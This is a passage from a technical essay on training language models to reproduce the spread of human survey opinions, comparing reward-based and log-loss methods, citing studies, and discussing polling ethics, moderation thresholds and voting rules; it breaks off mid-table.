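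Differences between the respondents' profiles may also hide some of the loss of minority views, as in the earlier example of two groups with different majorities. Ma and colleagues measured divergence for groups defined by a single attribute, such as women, and people within those groups still have very different profiles. Their results don't show how often the eight answers for one person differed.

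### What equal weights do to the group of 100

Ma and colleagues gave the accuracy and distribution rewards equal weight. An idealised calculation shows the effect of this weighting when the model can't tell people apart.

Let p(k) be the share of people who give answer k and q(k) the model's share. On average, answer k earns p(k) for accuracy and p(k) − q(k) for distribution, which makes

2p(k) − q(k)

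If the model matches the group of 100 exactly, A earns 0.6, B earns 0.3 and C earns 0.1. A's reward is above average, so training makes A more common. The shares stop changing when every answer the model still gives earns the same reward and any answer it has dropped would earn less. This happens at 80% A, 20% B and 0% C, where A earns 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, B earns 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 and C would earn 0.2.

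There is no other stopping point that maximises the combined objective. Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026), in *MaD-RL*, prove that the distribution reward follows the gradient of half the squared distance between the two distributions. The combined training therefore maximises

Σ q(k)p(k) − ½ Σ (q(k) − p(k))²

which has a single peak. It's the same peak as for exact match minus a quarter of Σ q(k)², the undersized correction from the discussion of scoring rules.

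Giving the distribution reward more weight brings the optimum closer to the truth:

| Weight on distribution, relative to accuracy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 69% | 29% | 2% |
| 10 | 63% | 30% | 8% |

C appears only if the distribution reward is weighted more than about 2.3 times as heavily as accuracy. If A, B and C are ordered and training uses the version of the reward for ordered questions, equal weights lead to a 90/10/0 split, which is even more lopsided.

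A real training run would not produce exactly these figures, because the calculation leaves out GRPO's rescaling, the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the noise in the running record and the information in people's profiles. Ma and colleagues tested only one set of weights, so they don't show how changing the balance between the two rewards affects the results.

Combining accuracy with a target distribution doesn't always create this conflict. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems while dividing its solutions evenly among five languages. When the language reward had 10% to 45% of the weight, the median divergence from an even split was below 0.008. A solution can be correct in any language, so the accuracy reward gave the model little incentive to depart from an even split. In a divided population, however, rewarding exact matches with individual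 answers directly pushes a model away from the true split.

Like Sinha and colleagues' method, this kind of reward can't make an answer more likely if it doesn't appear in the group, as Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge. If a model has come to always answer A for every Republican, the running record can show that B is missing, but there is no B answer to reward.

### Learning one person's opinions

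Rewarding exact matches makes more sense when the target is one person, who normally gives one answer to each question. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate model for each of 18 Swiss election candidates, six German parties and 21 US voters. Each model learned from that person's or party's answers to some political questions, then predicted their answers to others. It wrote out its reasoning before answering, and GRPO rewarded it mainly for reaching the recorded answer.

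The prompt contained no profile beyond the country, so the model had to learn the person's views from the rewards. Some versions began with supervised training. For the Swiss candidates and US voters, this training used arguments for and against each policy that another language model had written. The table gives the accuracy for Magistral 24B, the largest model tested.

| Method | Swiss candidates | German parties | US voters |
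|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers in the prompt, no training | 71% | 45% | 42% |
| Supervised training | 71% | 73% | 53% |
| Exact-match reward | 68% | 72% | 62% |
| Supervised training, then exact-match reward | 74% | 75% | 62% |

Always giving each German party's most common answer from the training questions would be right 61% of the time, so 75% is a real improvement. The Swiss questions were easier because they allowed only yes or no. Exact match worked best after supervised training in most of the tests, including those with two smaller models.

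Even when a model is predicting one person's answers, uncertainty can keep it from predicting the rarer ones. The German and US questions also allowed "neutral", and the models were worst at recognising neutral answers from the US voters. Voters who gave more neutral answers were harder to predict (the correlation between the share of neutral answers and accuracy was −0.68). Berdoz and colleagues suggest that "neutral" covers several things, including uncertainty and a reluctance to commit. Exact match could add to the problem, because a model that assigns a voter a 45% chance of saying yes, 30% of saying no and 25% of being neutral gets its highest expected score by answering yes.

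Berdoz and colleagues also placed the Swiss candidates and their models on a political map. The models of right-wing candidates were further left than the candidates themselves, and the models of left-wing and centrist candidates were further right. A parliament made up of these models would look less divided than the real one. Random mistakes could cause part of this, since changing some of a strongly partisan candidate's answers at random tends to move that candidate towards the middle.

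Left-wing candidates were also easier to model than right-wing ones. To test whether the model's own political leanings were responsible, Berdoz and colleagues reversed every candidate's answers and repeated the training. Predictions got worse for left-wing candidates and better for right-wing ones, but predictions for right-wing candidates with reversed answers were still less accurate than those for left-wing candidates with their original answers. The model's political bias may therefore not be the whole explanation. A simulated population that combined many of these individual models would represent some parts of the political spectrum less accurately than others.

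In principle, combining accurate models of every individual would avoid minority erasure completely. But Berdoz and colleagues say that training enough models for a representative sample is currently too expensive. Each model also needs dozens of answers from the person it represents, so a user would first have to survey the population on related questions.

### Where theory and experiment agree and clash

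The theory is best at predicting the direction of change. Ziaei's share reward and the all-or-nothing shopping reward both moved models towards the answer with the highest expected reward. Kulkarni and colleagues saw a similar shift when they rewarded only correct answers. Their models initially used five languages about equally, but drifted towards Chinese on one set of mathematics problems and Spanish on another. When they trained the model to write programs, it mostly returned to Python.

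The theory is less accurate about how far a model will move. In the group of 100, a model at 80/20/0 would match 54% of people, compared with 60% for one that always answers A, so adding a distribution reward should reduce accuracy. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, it raised accuracy by 0.8 points on the training questions and lowered it by 0.4 on the new ones, and neither difference is large compared with the variation between runs. The exact-match model was probably still far from the highest accuracy it could have reached, which would explain why adding the distribution reward did little to reduce accuracy.

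GRPO also doesn't maximise quite the quantity that the simple theory assumes. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that, with large groups of answers, its rescaling replaces the chance q of a correct answer with

(2/π) arcsin √q

For a mathematics problem, this doesn't change the goal, because the formula always rises with q. But when people disagree, training maximises the average of this curve over their answers, and that average isn't linear in the model's probabilities. With two possible answers, the best policy is still to give the majority's answer every time, and the same is true for the 60/30/10 split. For a 40/35/25 split, however, the optimum is about 73/18/8, so the minority answers keep some probability. Ziaei, Ma and colleagues, and Berdoz and colleagues all used groups of only eight, which weakens this effect because rare answers are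 often absent from a group.

None of these experiments directly tested the theory's main prediction. A direct test would take a model that already gives a population's answers in the right proportions, train it further with exact match alone, and compare many sampled answers to the same prompt before and after. Ziaei's exact-match model started at 38.4% accuracy, well below the 52.6% from always giving each question's most common answer, and Ma and colleagues' model also began with large errors. Correcting those errors can improve a model's match with the population for some time before any loss of minority answers outweighs the improvement.

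## Experiments that train on the distribution itself

A developer can use the same 100 survey answers for supervised training instead of rewarding the model for matching them. Log loss on the model's token probabilities is lowest when they match the 60/30/10 split in the answers, whereas the expected reward for matching is highest at 100/0/0.

The developer can present each person's answer as a separate example or give the model the group's shares directly. If q(k) is the model's probability for answer k, the average loss is the same either way:

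−0.6 ln q(A) − 0.3 ln q(B) − 0.1 ln q(C)

Training on individual answers has the same target but is noisier, because one small batch may contain more Bs than the next. Training only on the most common answer has a different target. Suh and colleagues tried all of these methods on Llama 2 7B, an older open-weight model. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from people's answers on questions the model hadn't seen (lower is better).

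| Training target | New Pew questions | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer only | 0.163 | 0.178 |
| 50 answers, divided by share | 0.110 | 0.130 |
| 100 answers, divided by share | 0.107 | 0.123 |
| The shares themselves | 0.106 | 0.121 |

An even split would score 0.178 on the Pew questions and 0.208 on the long-running US General Social Survey, so training on the most common answer achieved little. The advantage of using the shares themselves is never more than 0.009 and is in every case smaller than the rounding error Suh and colleagues estimate, though they say the advantage is too large to come from rounding.

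Accurate probabilities don't help a model reproduce a population's spread if the software always picks the most likely answer, as it does at temperature 0. Ziaei used supervised learning to train Qwen 3.5 9B on individual World Values Survey answers, then tested it at that setting. Its spread ratio fell from 0.73 before training to 0.68 after.

### How many answers a model needs

Skobelev and colleagues measured how the spread of a model's answers changes as it trains on more survey responses. They fine-tuned four small models on the General Social Survey, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked for one option. For every question and group with at least 60 respondents, they calculated the collision ratio, which is above 1 when a model's answers vary too little.

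Before training, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, depending on the survey. Once the training set passed about 3,000 answers, all four stayed within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. These are the medians for the General Social Survey:

| Model | Before training | Highest at any training size | With all the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 1.95 | 1.00 |
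| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.19 | 1.01 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 1.61 | 1.18 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.99 | 2.22 | 0.99 |

Three thousand training answers can't have included even one example for most of the combinations of question and group in this test, which covered 18,270 on the General Social Survey alone. At that point, the models had probably learned roughly how divided people tend to be, but not yet how each group divides on each question.

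The distributions also became more accurate as the training sets grew. Across the models and surveys, the median total variation distance fell from 0.32–0.76 to 0.06–0.11 when measured against respondents including those whose answers the models had trained on. Against people whose answers were not used to train the models or monitor training, it fell from 0.38–0.80 to 0.19–0.28. Much of the remaining distance could be survey noise, because some of these comparisons involve only five people, and even a perfect model would be about 0.23 away from five respondents on a question with a 60/30/10 split in answers.

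### A bound on the diversity gap

Skobelev and colleagues prove that a model with a low enough log loss must have roughly the right spread. Let C(p) be the chance that two random people agree, and C(q) the chance that two independent answers from the model agree. Then

|C(q) − C(p)| ≤ √( Σ p(k) ln(p(k)/q(k)) )

The sum under the root is the extra log loss that the model incurs by giving q instead of p. The proof has three steps:

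1. Each C is the average of a quantity that is 1 when two draws match and 0 when they don't. The two averages can't differ by more than the total variation distance between pairs drawn from people and pairs drawn from the model.
2. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, says that total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence.
3. The KL divergence between independent pairs is twice the divergence between single answers, which cancels the half.

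For the group of 100, a model at 80/15/5 has an extra log loss of 0.105, so the bound allows its collision ratio to differ from the human level by up to 0.32. The actual difference is 0.665 − 0.46, or about 0.2. The bound guarantees a collision ratio within 10% of the human level only if the extra loss falls to about 0.002.

The trained models' gaps were much smaller than this bound allows. Their median extra log loss was between 0.012 and 0.045, which would allow gaps of 0.11 to 0.21, but the median gaps were between 0.018 and 0.031. The bound also doesn't hold in reverse, since a model can have the right spread and still have a high log loss, as the reversed 10/30/60 model does.

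### Why a small dataset can make things worse

Suppose a model simply copies the shares among the people it trained on. If it saw one person, it repeats that person's answer forever. If it saw n people from the 60/30/10 population, two of its answers agree with an average probability of

0.46 + 0.54/n

With five people this is 0.57, about 1.23 times the human rate. The shares are exactly right when averaged over many such models, but a typical model is too narrow because it overweights the answers that happened to be in its sample.

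Skobelev and colleagues give a general formula for this. Let b(k) be the difference between the average trained model's probability for answer k and the true share. The expected gap in agreement is then the sum of three terms:

- the variance of the probabilities from one training run to another
- the squared bias, Σ b(k)²
- the alignment term, 2 Σ p(k)b(k)

Variance and squared bias can only make the answers narrower on average, but the alignment term can make them narrower or wider. For a model that always splits its probability evenly over A, B and C, the alignment term is −0.25, and the squared bias offsets only 0.13 of that. The collision ratio is 0.72, so the answers vary too much.

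Qwen 3.5 2B began with almost exactly the human spread on the General Social Survey, but training on a small dataset pushed its ratio to 2.22. The initial match was misleading, because every untrained model in the experiment had a median total variation distance of at least 0.32 from people's answers. Qwen had about the right spread, but often over the wrong answers, so training that began to correct the answers could easily disturb the spread.

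Skobelev and colleagues can't say which of the three terms caused the jump, since that would take many training runs on the same survey. They did train repeatedly on two artificial languages whose true probabilities they knew. In one, models trained on only 500 sequences repeated themselves about 4.5 times as often as they should have. Variation between runs alone would have made the excess even larger, but bias partly offset it.

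More data removes this kind of error, but not a bias toward the majority that is built into the training objective, as in RLHF.

### New questions and new groups

Someone who already has survey answers to a question has little need for a model's prediction, so the harder test is a question that nobody has asked yet. Suh and colleagues built SubPOP, a dataset of 3,229 questions from Pew surveys with the shares of each answer in 22 groups of Americans, or about 70,000 pairs of question and group. They minimised the KL divergence from the human shares to the model's token probabilities, which amounts to training on log loss.

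They tested four models on OpinionQA questions, which come from other Pew surveys, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. Training reduced the Wasserstein distance by 32% to 42% compared with the best prompt for each model. For Llama 3 70B, the largest model, the distance fell from 0.138 to 0.094 on OpinionQA and from 0.160 to 0.096 on the General Social Survey. With the best prompt, this model closed 27% of the gap between an even split and a fresh sample of people on both tests. Training raised that to 57% on OpinionQA and 64% on the General Social Survey.

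Training also improved the model's answers for groups that weren't in the training data. SubPOP has no age groups, but training Llama 2 7B on it closed an average of 45% of the gap between the model's prompted answers and a fresh human sample for people of different ages. The average was 47% for groups in the training data.

These averages could hide the problem Ma and colleagues found, that a model fitted to shares loses most of the differences between groups. Suh and colleagues checked for this by asking the model to answer for people with one level of education and comparing its answers with those of people at every other level. The match got worse the further apart the two levels were, much as it does between real groups, even for levels missing from the training data. The untrained model didn't show this pattern. The two studies used different models, data and measures, so it isn't clear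 why Ma and colleagues' model did so much worse.

Training can also undo much of the damage from earlier post-training. The chat version of Llama 2 7B started at 0.308 on OpinionQA, far worse than an even split, because it put most of its probability on particular letters such as A. Survey training brought it to 0.109, nearly as good as the 0.106 that the base model reached. On the General Social Survey, the chat version reached 0.148 and the base model 0.121, so starting from the base model helped more on a less familiar survey.

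Training on a quarter of the data produced about three-quarters of the improvement. Suh and colleagues extrapolate that 25 times as much data would reduce Mistral 7B's distance on OpinionQA from 0.096 to 0.07, still more than twice that of a fresh human sample. That much data would be equivalent to about 1,300 Pew surveys, and Pew runs about 20 a year.

### Training on many kinds of variation

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) draws on over 40 sources to compile more than 90 tasks with many possible answers. The tasks include predicting a person's survey answers or favourite chatbot replies, writing poems in a set form, and drawing numbers from a random distribution.

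Each training example describes a task and then lists several inputs and outputs in random order. The model trains with log loss on the outputs alone. It must predict the first output from little more than the description, so it minimises its expected loss by spreading probability over every output that fits, in proportion to how likely each one is. On later outputs, it can lower its loss by inferring from the earlier ones which person or process produced them. The model sees the data only once, because log loss on samples gives well-calibrated probabilities only if the model doesn't start memorising them.

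The table compares three versions of each model on two sources not used in training. Calibration error uses individual people's answers to the World Values Survey. A model does well if, for example, the options it gives about a 30% chance are chosen about 30% of the time. Unlike the version based on majority votes, this test doesn't penalise a model for describing disagreement. Divergence is the Jensen–Shannon divergence from national survey results in the GlobalOpinionQA dataset. Lower is better for both.

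| Model | Measure | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Calibration error | 0.015 | 0.223 | 0.006 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Divergence | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | Calibration error | 0.020 | 0.191 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3 14B | Divergence | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Calibration error | 0.012 | 0.024 | 0.005 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Divergence | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

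Across five datasets and three models, the Spectrum-tuned version had the best calibration in 9 of 15 cases. But on one other set of opinions, Spectrum tuning raised Gemma's calibration error from 0.069 to 0.116. The instruction-tuned versions of Gemma and Qwen were worse calibrated than the pretrained versions on all five datasets.

Spectrum Tuning matches distributions modestly better than pretrained models do. In 21 comparisons, it was better in 10, about the same in 10 and worse in one. These comparisons exclude any probability the model puts on invalid answers, so they don't show one of the method's main benefits. Tuned models put over 90% of their probability on valid answers, compared with only about half for pretrained models. Sorensen and colleagues believe their method is the first to match distributions in unseen datasets better than pretrained models do, although Suh and colleagues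 had already done so for surveys.

The most useful result may be that changing the training data changed the divergence even when the method stayed the same. Averaged over models and tasks, the divergence was 0.083 for pretrained models, 0.228 for instruction-tuned ones and 0.069 after Spectrum Tuning. Applying the same method to a small set of tasks with single correct answers gave 0.111, worse than no tuning, while an equally small set of Spectrum data gave 0.086. This supports Karouzos and colleagues' suspicion that the data can matter as much as the method.

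Instruction-tuned models recovered fully after Spectrum Tuning, reaching 0.069. But on tests of general ability, Spectrum-tuned models performed about as well as pretrained ones and generally worse than instruction-tuned ones. A developer who wants both a capable assistant and accurate distributions may need two models.

### New topics and new countries

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a model with only 1 billion parameters on OpinionQA, which cut its average Wasserstein distance on held-out questions from 0.22 to 0.13. Adjusting the temperature alone lowered it to 0.17. How far the training carries over to other subjects depends on how closely they are related. Training on politics, for example, can help with questions about trust in institutions, but Jo also warns of unpredictable side effects.

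Jo also tried short written answers, using questions from the game show *Family Feud* that 100 people had answered in their own words. This was much harder. Training reduced the total variation distance on new questions by 7 points, but only to 0.67, and for about a fifth of the questions none of the model's answers matched any person's. The model also lost some of its creative ability.

Another approach is to give the model related survey results when it answers. Evi-DA, a method that Pham, Qu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evidence-based Distributional Alignment for Large Language Models*, works in three steps:

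1. It looks up as many as ten related World Values Survey questions, with the shares of each answer in the country concerned.
2. The model predicts what kind of person would choose each option of the new question, rating them low, medium or high on eight values, such as support for equality.
3. The model uses these ratings and the survey results to write a percentage for each option.

Pham and colleagues then train the model with GRPO. The reward combines the accuracy of the ratings, correct formatting, and 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the written and true shares.

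On 2,203 questions from Pew's international surveys, the average divergence was 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. That was 44% lower than for token probabilities and 33% lower than for ordinary written percentages. On 200 questions from 2025 about subjects that the World Values Survey doesn't cover, such as music and food, the divergence rose to 0.23, which was still 21% lower than for the best competing method.

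Only part of this came from reinforcement learning, since Evi-DA already beat the earlier methods on the Pew questions without any training. GRPO improved the Pew results for every model but one, but it made two of the smaller models worse on the unfamiliar subjects. The method also needs existing survey data from the country it is applied to, so these results don't show that it would work for a country nobody has surveyed.

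In *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, Huang, Li and Shao (2025) start from the idea that a model may be unable to predict how many people like sports cars but may still predict that younger people like them more. They first fit the model to the shares in each group, as Suh and colleagues did. Then they take pairs of groups that differ in one respect, such as living in a town or in the country, and train the model to apply a consistent shift between them. Small groups benefit most, because the shift draws on many pairs of groups instead of a handful of respondents.

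The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence for Qwen3 32B on World Values Survey data.

| Method | New questions | New populations | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.342 | 0.317 | 0.281 |
| Fitting the shares | 0.200 | 0.179 | 0.185 |
| Fitting the shares, then the shifts | 0.183 | 0.169 | 0.180 |

Most of the gain came from fitting the shares. The second stage helped in every case, but it helped least when both the questions and the populations were new.

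Huang and colleagues also compare their method with simply tallying the answers from a small sample of people, a baseline that most of this research leaves out. Averaged over five surveys, the tally had a Wasserstein distance of 0.135 from the full survey. Fitting Qwen3 32B to the same sample gave 0.119, and fitting Llama 3 8B gave 0.139, slightly worse than the tally. Adding the second stage reduced the distance to 0.103 for Qwen and 0.113 for Llama. Huang and colleagues estimate that their method reduces the number of real answers needed by 53% to 69%.

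### Proper scores as rewards

Log loss on token probabilities can't directly grade percentages that a model writes after a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning can, because it needs only a score for the finished text. *Beyond Binary Rewards*, by Damani and colleagues, applies this to questions with one right answer. The model gives an answer and its confidence c, and earns

[correct] − (c − [correct])²

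where [correct] is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second part is a Brier penalty. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the model does best by stating c = p, and its expected reward is then p − p(1 − p), or p². The reward therefore encourages the model to choose the likeliest answer and to be honest about its chances.

If "correct" meant matching a random member of the group of 100, answering A with 60% confidence would score 0.36 on average, B with 30% would score 0.09, and C with 10% would score 0.01. The model would therefore always reply "A, 60%". The user learns more from this than from A alone, but B and C never appear, and a group split 60/20/20 would get the same reply. To represent everyone, the model has to write out the whole distribution and be scored on all of it with a proper scoring rule.

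The choice of proper score can also matter. In August 2026, Turtel and colleagues compared five of them as rewards for predicting events and found that they led to different behaviour, even though all five give the model the same incentive to be honest. Two scores can have the same optimum but push a model towards it with different strength. Suppose a model's token probabilities for the group of 100 are 98/1/1. With steps of the same size, training on log loss lowers A's underlying score by an average of 0.38 per respondent, while training on Brier loss lowers it by 0.02. When a model is nearly certain, small changes in its underlying scores barely change its probabilities. Log loss, unlike Brier loss, is steep enough there to make up for this.

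Damani et al. and Turtel et al. both use questions with a single outcome. A forecaster who learns more about an event can move closer to 0% or 100%, but a model that knew everything about the group of 100 would still write 60/30/10. The grader must therefore treat one person's answer as the outcome, rather than the majority's.

A population also has an advantage over a single event because many people can answer the same question. Suppose a population splits 60/30/10 between A, B and C, and GRPO compares a reply of 60/30/10 with one of 67/33/0 by their Brier loss against one random respondent. The reply that leaves out C has the lower loss if the respondent chose A, which happens 60% of the time. Its average loss is higher only because its loss is much higher when the respondent chose C. But standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so with only two replies the size of the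 difference has no effect, and training would favour the reply that leaves out C. If the grader averages the loss over the whole population first, the accurate reply always has the lower loss.

When the true shares are known, training can also use rewards that aren't proper scores for single answers. Evi-DA's reward has the right target because it is highest when the written and true shares are identical. But if the same formula compared the written shares with one respondent at a time, the best reply for the group of 100 would be about 76/23/1.

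## Arguments about which answer suits which use

A developer can train a model to give any of the three forms of answer, and the right choice depends on how the answer will be used. A researcher might combine it with thousands of others, while a website might delete a post because of it.

### Simulating survey respondents

Researchers who simulate respondents want the simulated answers to split the way real ones would. Using the most common answer for everyone doesn't achieve this, even though it is the best prediction for each individual. Suppose 20 out of 100 people skip a question and the other 80 split 48/24/8 among three answers. If the views of those who skipped it split the same way, filling in the most common answer for all 20 turns a 60/30/10 population into 68/24/8. Sampling their answers gives 60/30/10 on average.

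Modal answers also exaggerate the differences between groups. In the earlier example, 90% of city dwellers and 30% of country dwellers chose A, a difference of 60 percentage points. If a model gives each group its modal answer, the difference becomes 100 points.

The Pew Research Center found similar errors when it tested simulated respondents. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulations tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. Their overview of the experiment, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), adds that the errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A model that leans towards modal answers would produce both the exaggerated differences and the near-universal answers, but so would a model that stereotypes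 each group, and sampling wouldn't correct the stereotypes.

Sampling is the natural choice when each simulated person has to give an answer, and software can draw those answers from the percentages the model writes. A researcher who needs only the totals can use the percentages directly, because sampling would just add noise.

Even faithful sampling isn't ideal for testing a questionnaire before people see it. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers have a model fill in the form repeatedly, which can reveal confusing wording or a combination of answers that leads to a missing page. Suppose a page appears only after two answers, each given by 10% of people. If the answers are independent, faithful sampling reaches that page about once in 100 attempts. A tester would find mistakes faster by trying every option equally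 often.

Rothschild and colleagues wrote their report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for pollsters. They accept clearly labelled tests of this kind but are much more wary of using a model to fill gaps in survey data, and warier still of replacing respondents altogether. They warn that simulated answers can match the totals for single questions and still lose much of the variety among people. They also suspect that models are least accurate at simulating the populations that cost the most to survey, where simulation would save the most money.

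### Where polling organisations stand

*The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which AAPOR's members amended in June, doesn't ban simulated responses, but it defines respondents as human beings and requires researchers to identify any cases that AI created. Under the code, researchers shouldn't call AI-generated data a "poll" or "survey". If they combine it with real answers, they must make clear that not all the participants were human, report how many responses came from people, and explain how they generated the rest.

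The ICC/ESOMAR (2025) international code for market and opinion research makes a similar distinction in its definitions. It uses "person" only for human beings and "synthetic persona" for a digital imitation of one.

Some organisations go further and do not use simulated data to measure public opinion. Pew Research Center (2026) has a policy against using AI to create or model public opinion, and ran its experiments with simulated respondents only to learn about the method. FiftyPlusOne, a website that averages polls, explains in *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* that it leaves simulated data out of its averages and election forecasts.

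In Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?*, Courtney Kennedy, who leads its work on survey methods, gives practical reasons for the policy. AI estimates tend to stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones, and understate disagreement. Better models might fix these problems, but they would not answer Kennedy's other objection that the purpose of polling is to ask real people for their views.

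All of these positions apply whether the model gives modal answers, samples or percentages. Under AAPOR's code, even a perfectly calibrated distribution wouldn't be a poll. Kennedy's objection seems strongest when a government wants to know what people need, because a poll gives people a chance to tell the government themselves. It matters less when a company is choosing between two versions of an advertisement, because an accurate prediction might be all anyone wants.

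### Telling a reader what people think

If a reader asks what people think of a proposed law, the best answer usually states the shares. Suppose 51% of people support the law and 49% oppose it. A model that reports only the most common answer would write "People support it", as it would if 99% did. Sampling would be worse, because about 49 of every 100 readers would come away believing that people oppose the law. A sampled answer can represent one person's view, but it is misleading as a description of the whole public.

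A model's percentages can look like survey results. AAPOR's code allows researchers to claim only as much precision as their methods justify, and a model's estimate doesn't come from a sample of people. The estimate can be as far off as a poll of six or seven people, and no careful pollster would print "60%" from a poll that small without a warning. "Most people, perhaps six in ten, according to a model's estimate" would be more honest, and a recent poll would be better still.

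Rounding the number doesn't help if the model is biased in one direction. According to FiftyPlusOne, the February 2026 paper *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* put daily questions to several models and compared the answers with polls from the 2024 US election. Every model overestimated how favourably people viewed Kamala Harris, often by a wide margin.

The right percentage also depends on who counts as "people". Support for A in the city and country example is 90%, 30% or 60%, depending on whether the reader means the city, the country or both. AAPOR's code requires researchers to define their population by characteristics such as location and age, and by date where it matters. A reader who asks a chatbot what people think usually specifies none of these. Sorensen and colleagues ask whose opinions a general-purpose assistant should match and leave the question open. A model that gives percentages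 can at least name the population it assumed, so the reader can object.

If 97% of people hold one view and 3% another, giving each a paragraph makes the public look evenly divided. Stating how much support each view has, as Sorensen and colleagues suggest, avoids this. For a question of fact, the reader also needs to know how certain each answer is, because the majority can be wrong.

This remedy fails if the shares are wrong. GPT-4o-mini overstated disagreement in nearly unanimous groups, so its percentages could restore some of the false balance they were meant to remove. In a statement, the European Survey Research Association (ESRA, 2026) similarly warns that poor-quality polls can make fringe opinions look more influential than they are, and that bots imitating human opinions make this worse.

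### Making one decision for a group

When a model has to label content or make a single choice for a group, such as whether a website should remove a post, the modal answer has clear advantages. It agrees with a randomly chosen member of the group more often than any other policy does, and it treats identical posts identically. With sampling, the website might delete one person's joke but leave the same joke up when somebody else posts it. Sorensen and colleagues argue more generally that randomness is undesirable where developers need tight control over a model's behaviour.

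Consistency disadvantages the minority, though. Suppose 51% of people find each of 1,000 posts acceptable and 49% find it offensive. A model that always gives the most common view would keep all 1,000. Everyone would get their way on about half the posts if different people objected each time, but if the same 49% objected every time, they would never get their way.

The majority may also be the wrong people to ask. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, argue that the members of a group are typically well placed to judge whether a statement about them is harmful, because it would affect them most and they probably have the most relevant experience. Suppose 100 people judge a post that insults a group to which six of them belong. All six find it offensive, and so do 20 of the others. The most common answer is "acceptable", by 74 to 26. Reporting that 26% found it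 offensive is more informative, but it still leaves out that everyone in the targeted group did.

The people who label content may not represent the public either. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) points out that most crowd workers are fairly young, so majority votes can hide older adults' distinct views on ageing. Fleisig and colleagues cite earlier research in which combined labels matched the opinions of White annotators better than those of Black annotators, because the pool had too few Black annotators. Majorities can also be weak. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) gives agreement scores of 27% for a well-known set of emotion labels and 46% for a set of hate speech labels, where 0% is the agreement expected by chance and 100% is perfect agreement.

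Fleisig and colleagues built a system to predict what the group targeted by a comment would think of it. One model takes the comment along with a rater's demographics and answers to a short survey, including whether they consider toxic posts a problem. It then predicts how offensive that rater would find the comment, from 0 to 4. A second model predicts which group the comment targets. Combining them gives predicted ratings from raters in that group.

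The table compares this system with a baseline that knew nothing about the raters. The figures are average errors, so lower is better.

| Prediction | Baseline | With demographics and survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| One rater's score | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Variance among a comment's raters | 1.16 | 0.78 |
| Average score from the targeted group | 0.76 | 0.59 |

Identifying the target was harder. Fleisig and colleagues checked 100 comments by hand and found that the second model identified the targeted groups exactly in 58% of them and at least partly in 81%. When it picks the wrong group, the system predicts the opinions of the wrong people.

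They suggest using these predictions to find comments on which the targeted group probably disagrees with the majority, or on which raters are badly divided, and sending those to human moderators. They don't propose replacing the people concerned with predictions. They acknowledge that members of a group disagree among themselves, and that comments setting one group against another are difficult to handle this way. Choosing a better population therefore doesn't settle which kind of answer to use. If the targeted group splits 60/40, someone must still decide what to do about the 40%.

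One way to decide is to get the distribution and then apply a fixed rule to it. Suppose that leaving up a harmful post is three times as bad as removing a harmless one, and that a share s of the relevant people consider a post harmful. If everyone's judgement counts equally, the expected harm is 3s for leaving the post up and 1 − s for removing it, so removal is better whenever s is above 25%. A post that 26 people out of 100 considered harmful would come down, even though most people thought it acceptable.

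For a yes-or-no decision, using the most common answer means setting a threshold of 50%, which is right only if a wrong yes and a wrong no are equally bad. Stating the threshold openly keeps decisions just as consistent and lets people who dislike it argue about the number. The reported distribution is therefore useful for decisions as well as descriptions, although it doesn't determine the threshold.

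### Plurality rule and random dictatorship

Voting theorists have studied voting rules that resemble the modal and sampled answers. Under plurality rule, each voter names one option and the option with the most votes wins, so the winner is the modal answer. Under random dictatorship, someone draws one ballot at random and that voter's favourite wins. Each option's chance of winning is the share of voters who rank it first, as in faithful sampling. For the group of 100, A always wins under plurality rule, while under random dictatorship A, B and C have chances of 60%, 30% and 10%.

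Plurality rule guarantees as many people as possible their first choice. With two options, nobody can gain by voting against their real preference, but with three or more, some voters can. For example, a supporter of C who dislikes A may do better to vote for B if C has no chance of winning.

Random dictatorship removes this temptation. A ballot matters only if it is the one drawn, and then its owner does best to have named their real favourite. It also never picks an option that everyone likes less than some other option. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that when there are at least three options and voters may rank them in any order, no other kind of voting method has both properties. (The theorem allows some voters a greater chance of being drawn than others. Treating voters equally gives the version described here.)

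The price is that C wins one time in ten, even if the other 90 people can't stand it. Neither method looks for a compromise, because both ignore everything except first choices. Suppose 100 voters rank three options as follows:

- 40 voters prefer A to B and B to C
- 35 prefer B to C and C to A
- 25 prefer C to B and B to A

| Option | First choices, and chance under random dictatorship | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C |
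|---|---|---|---|---|
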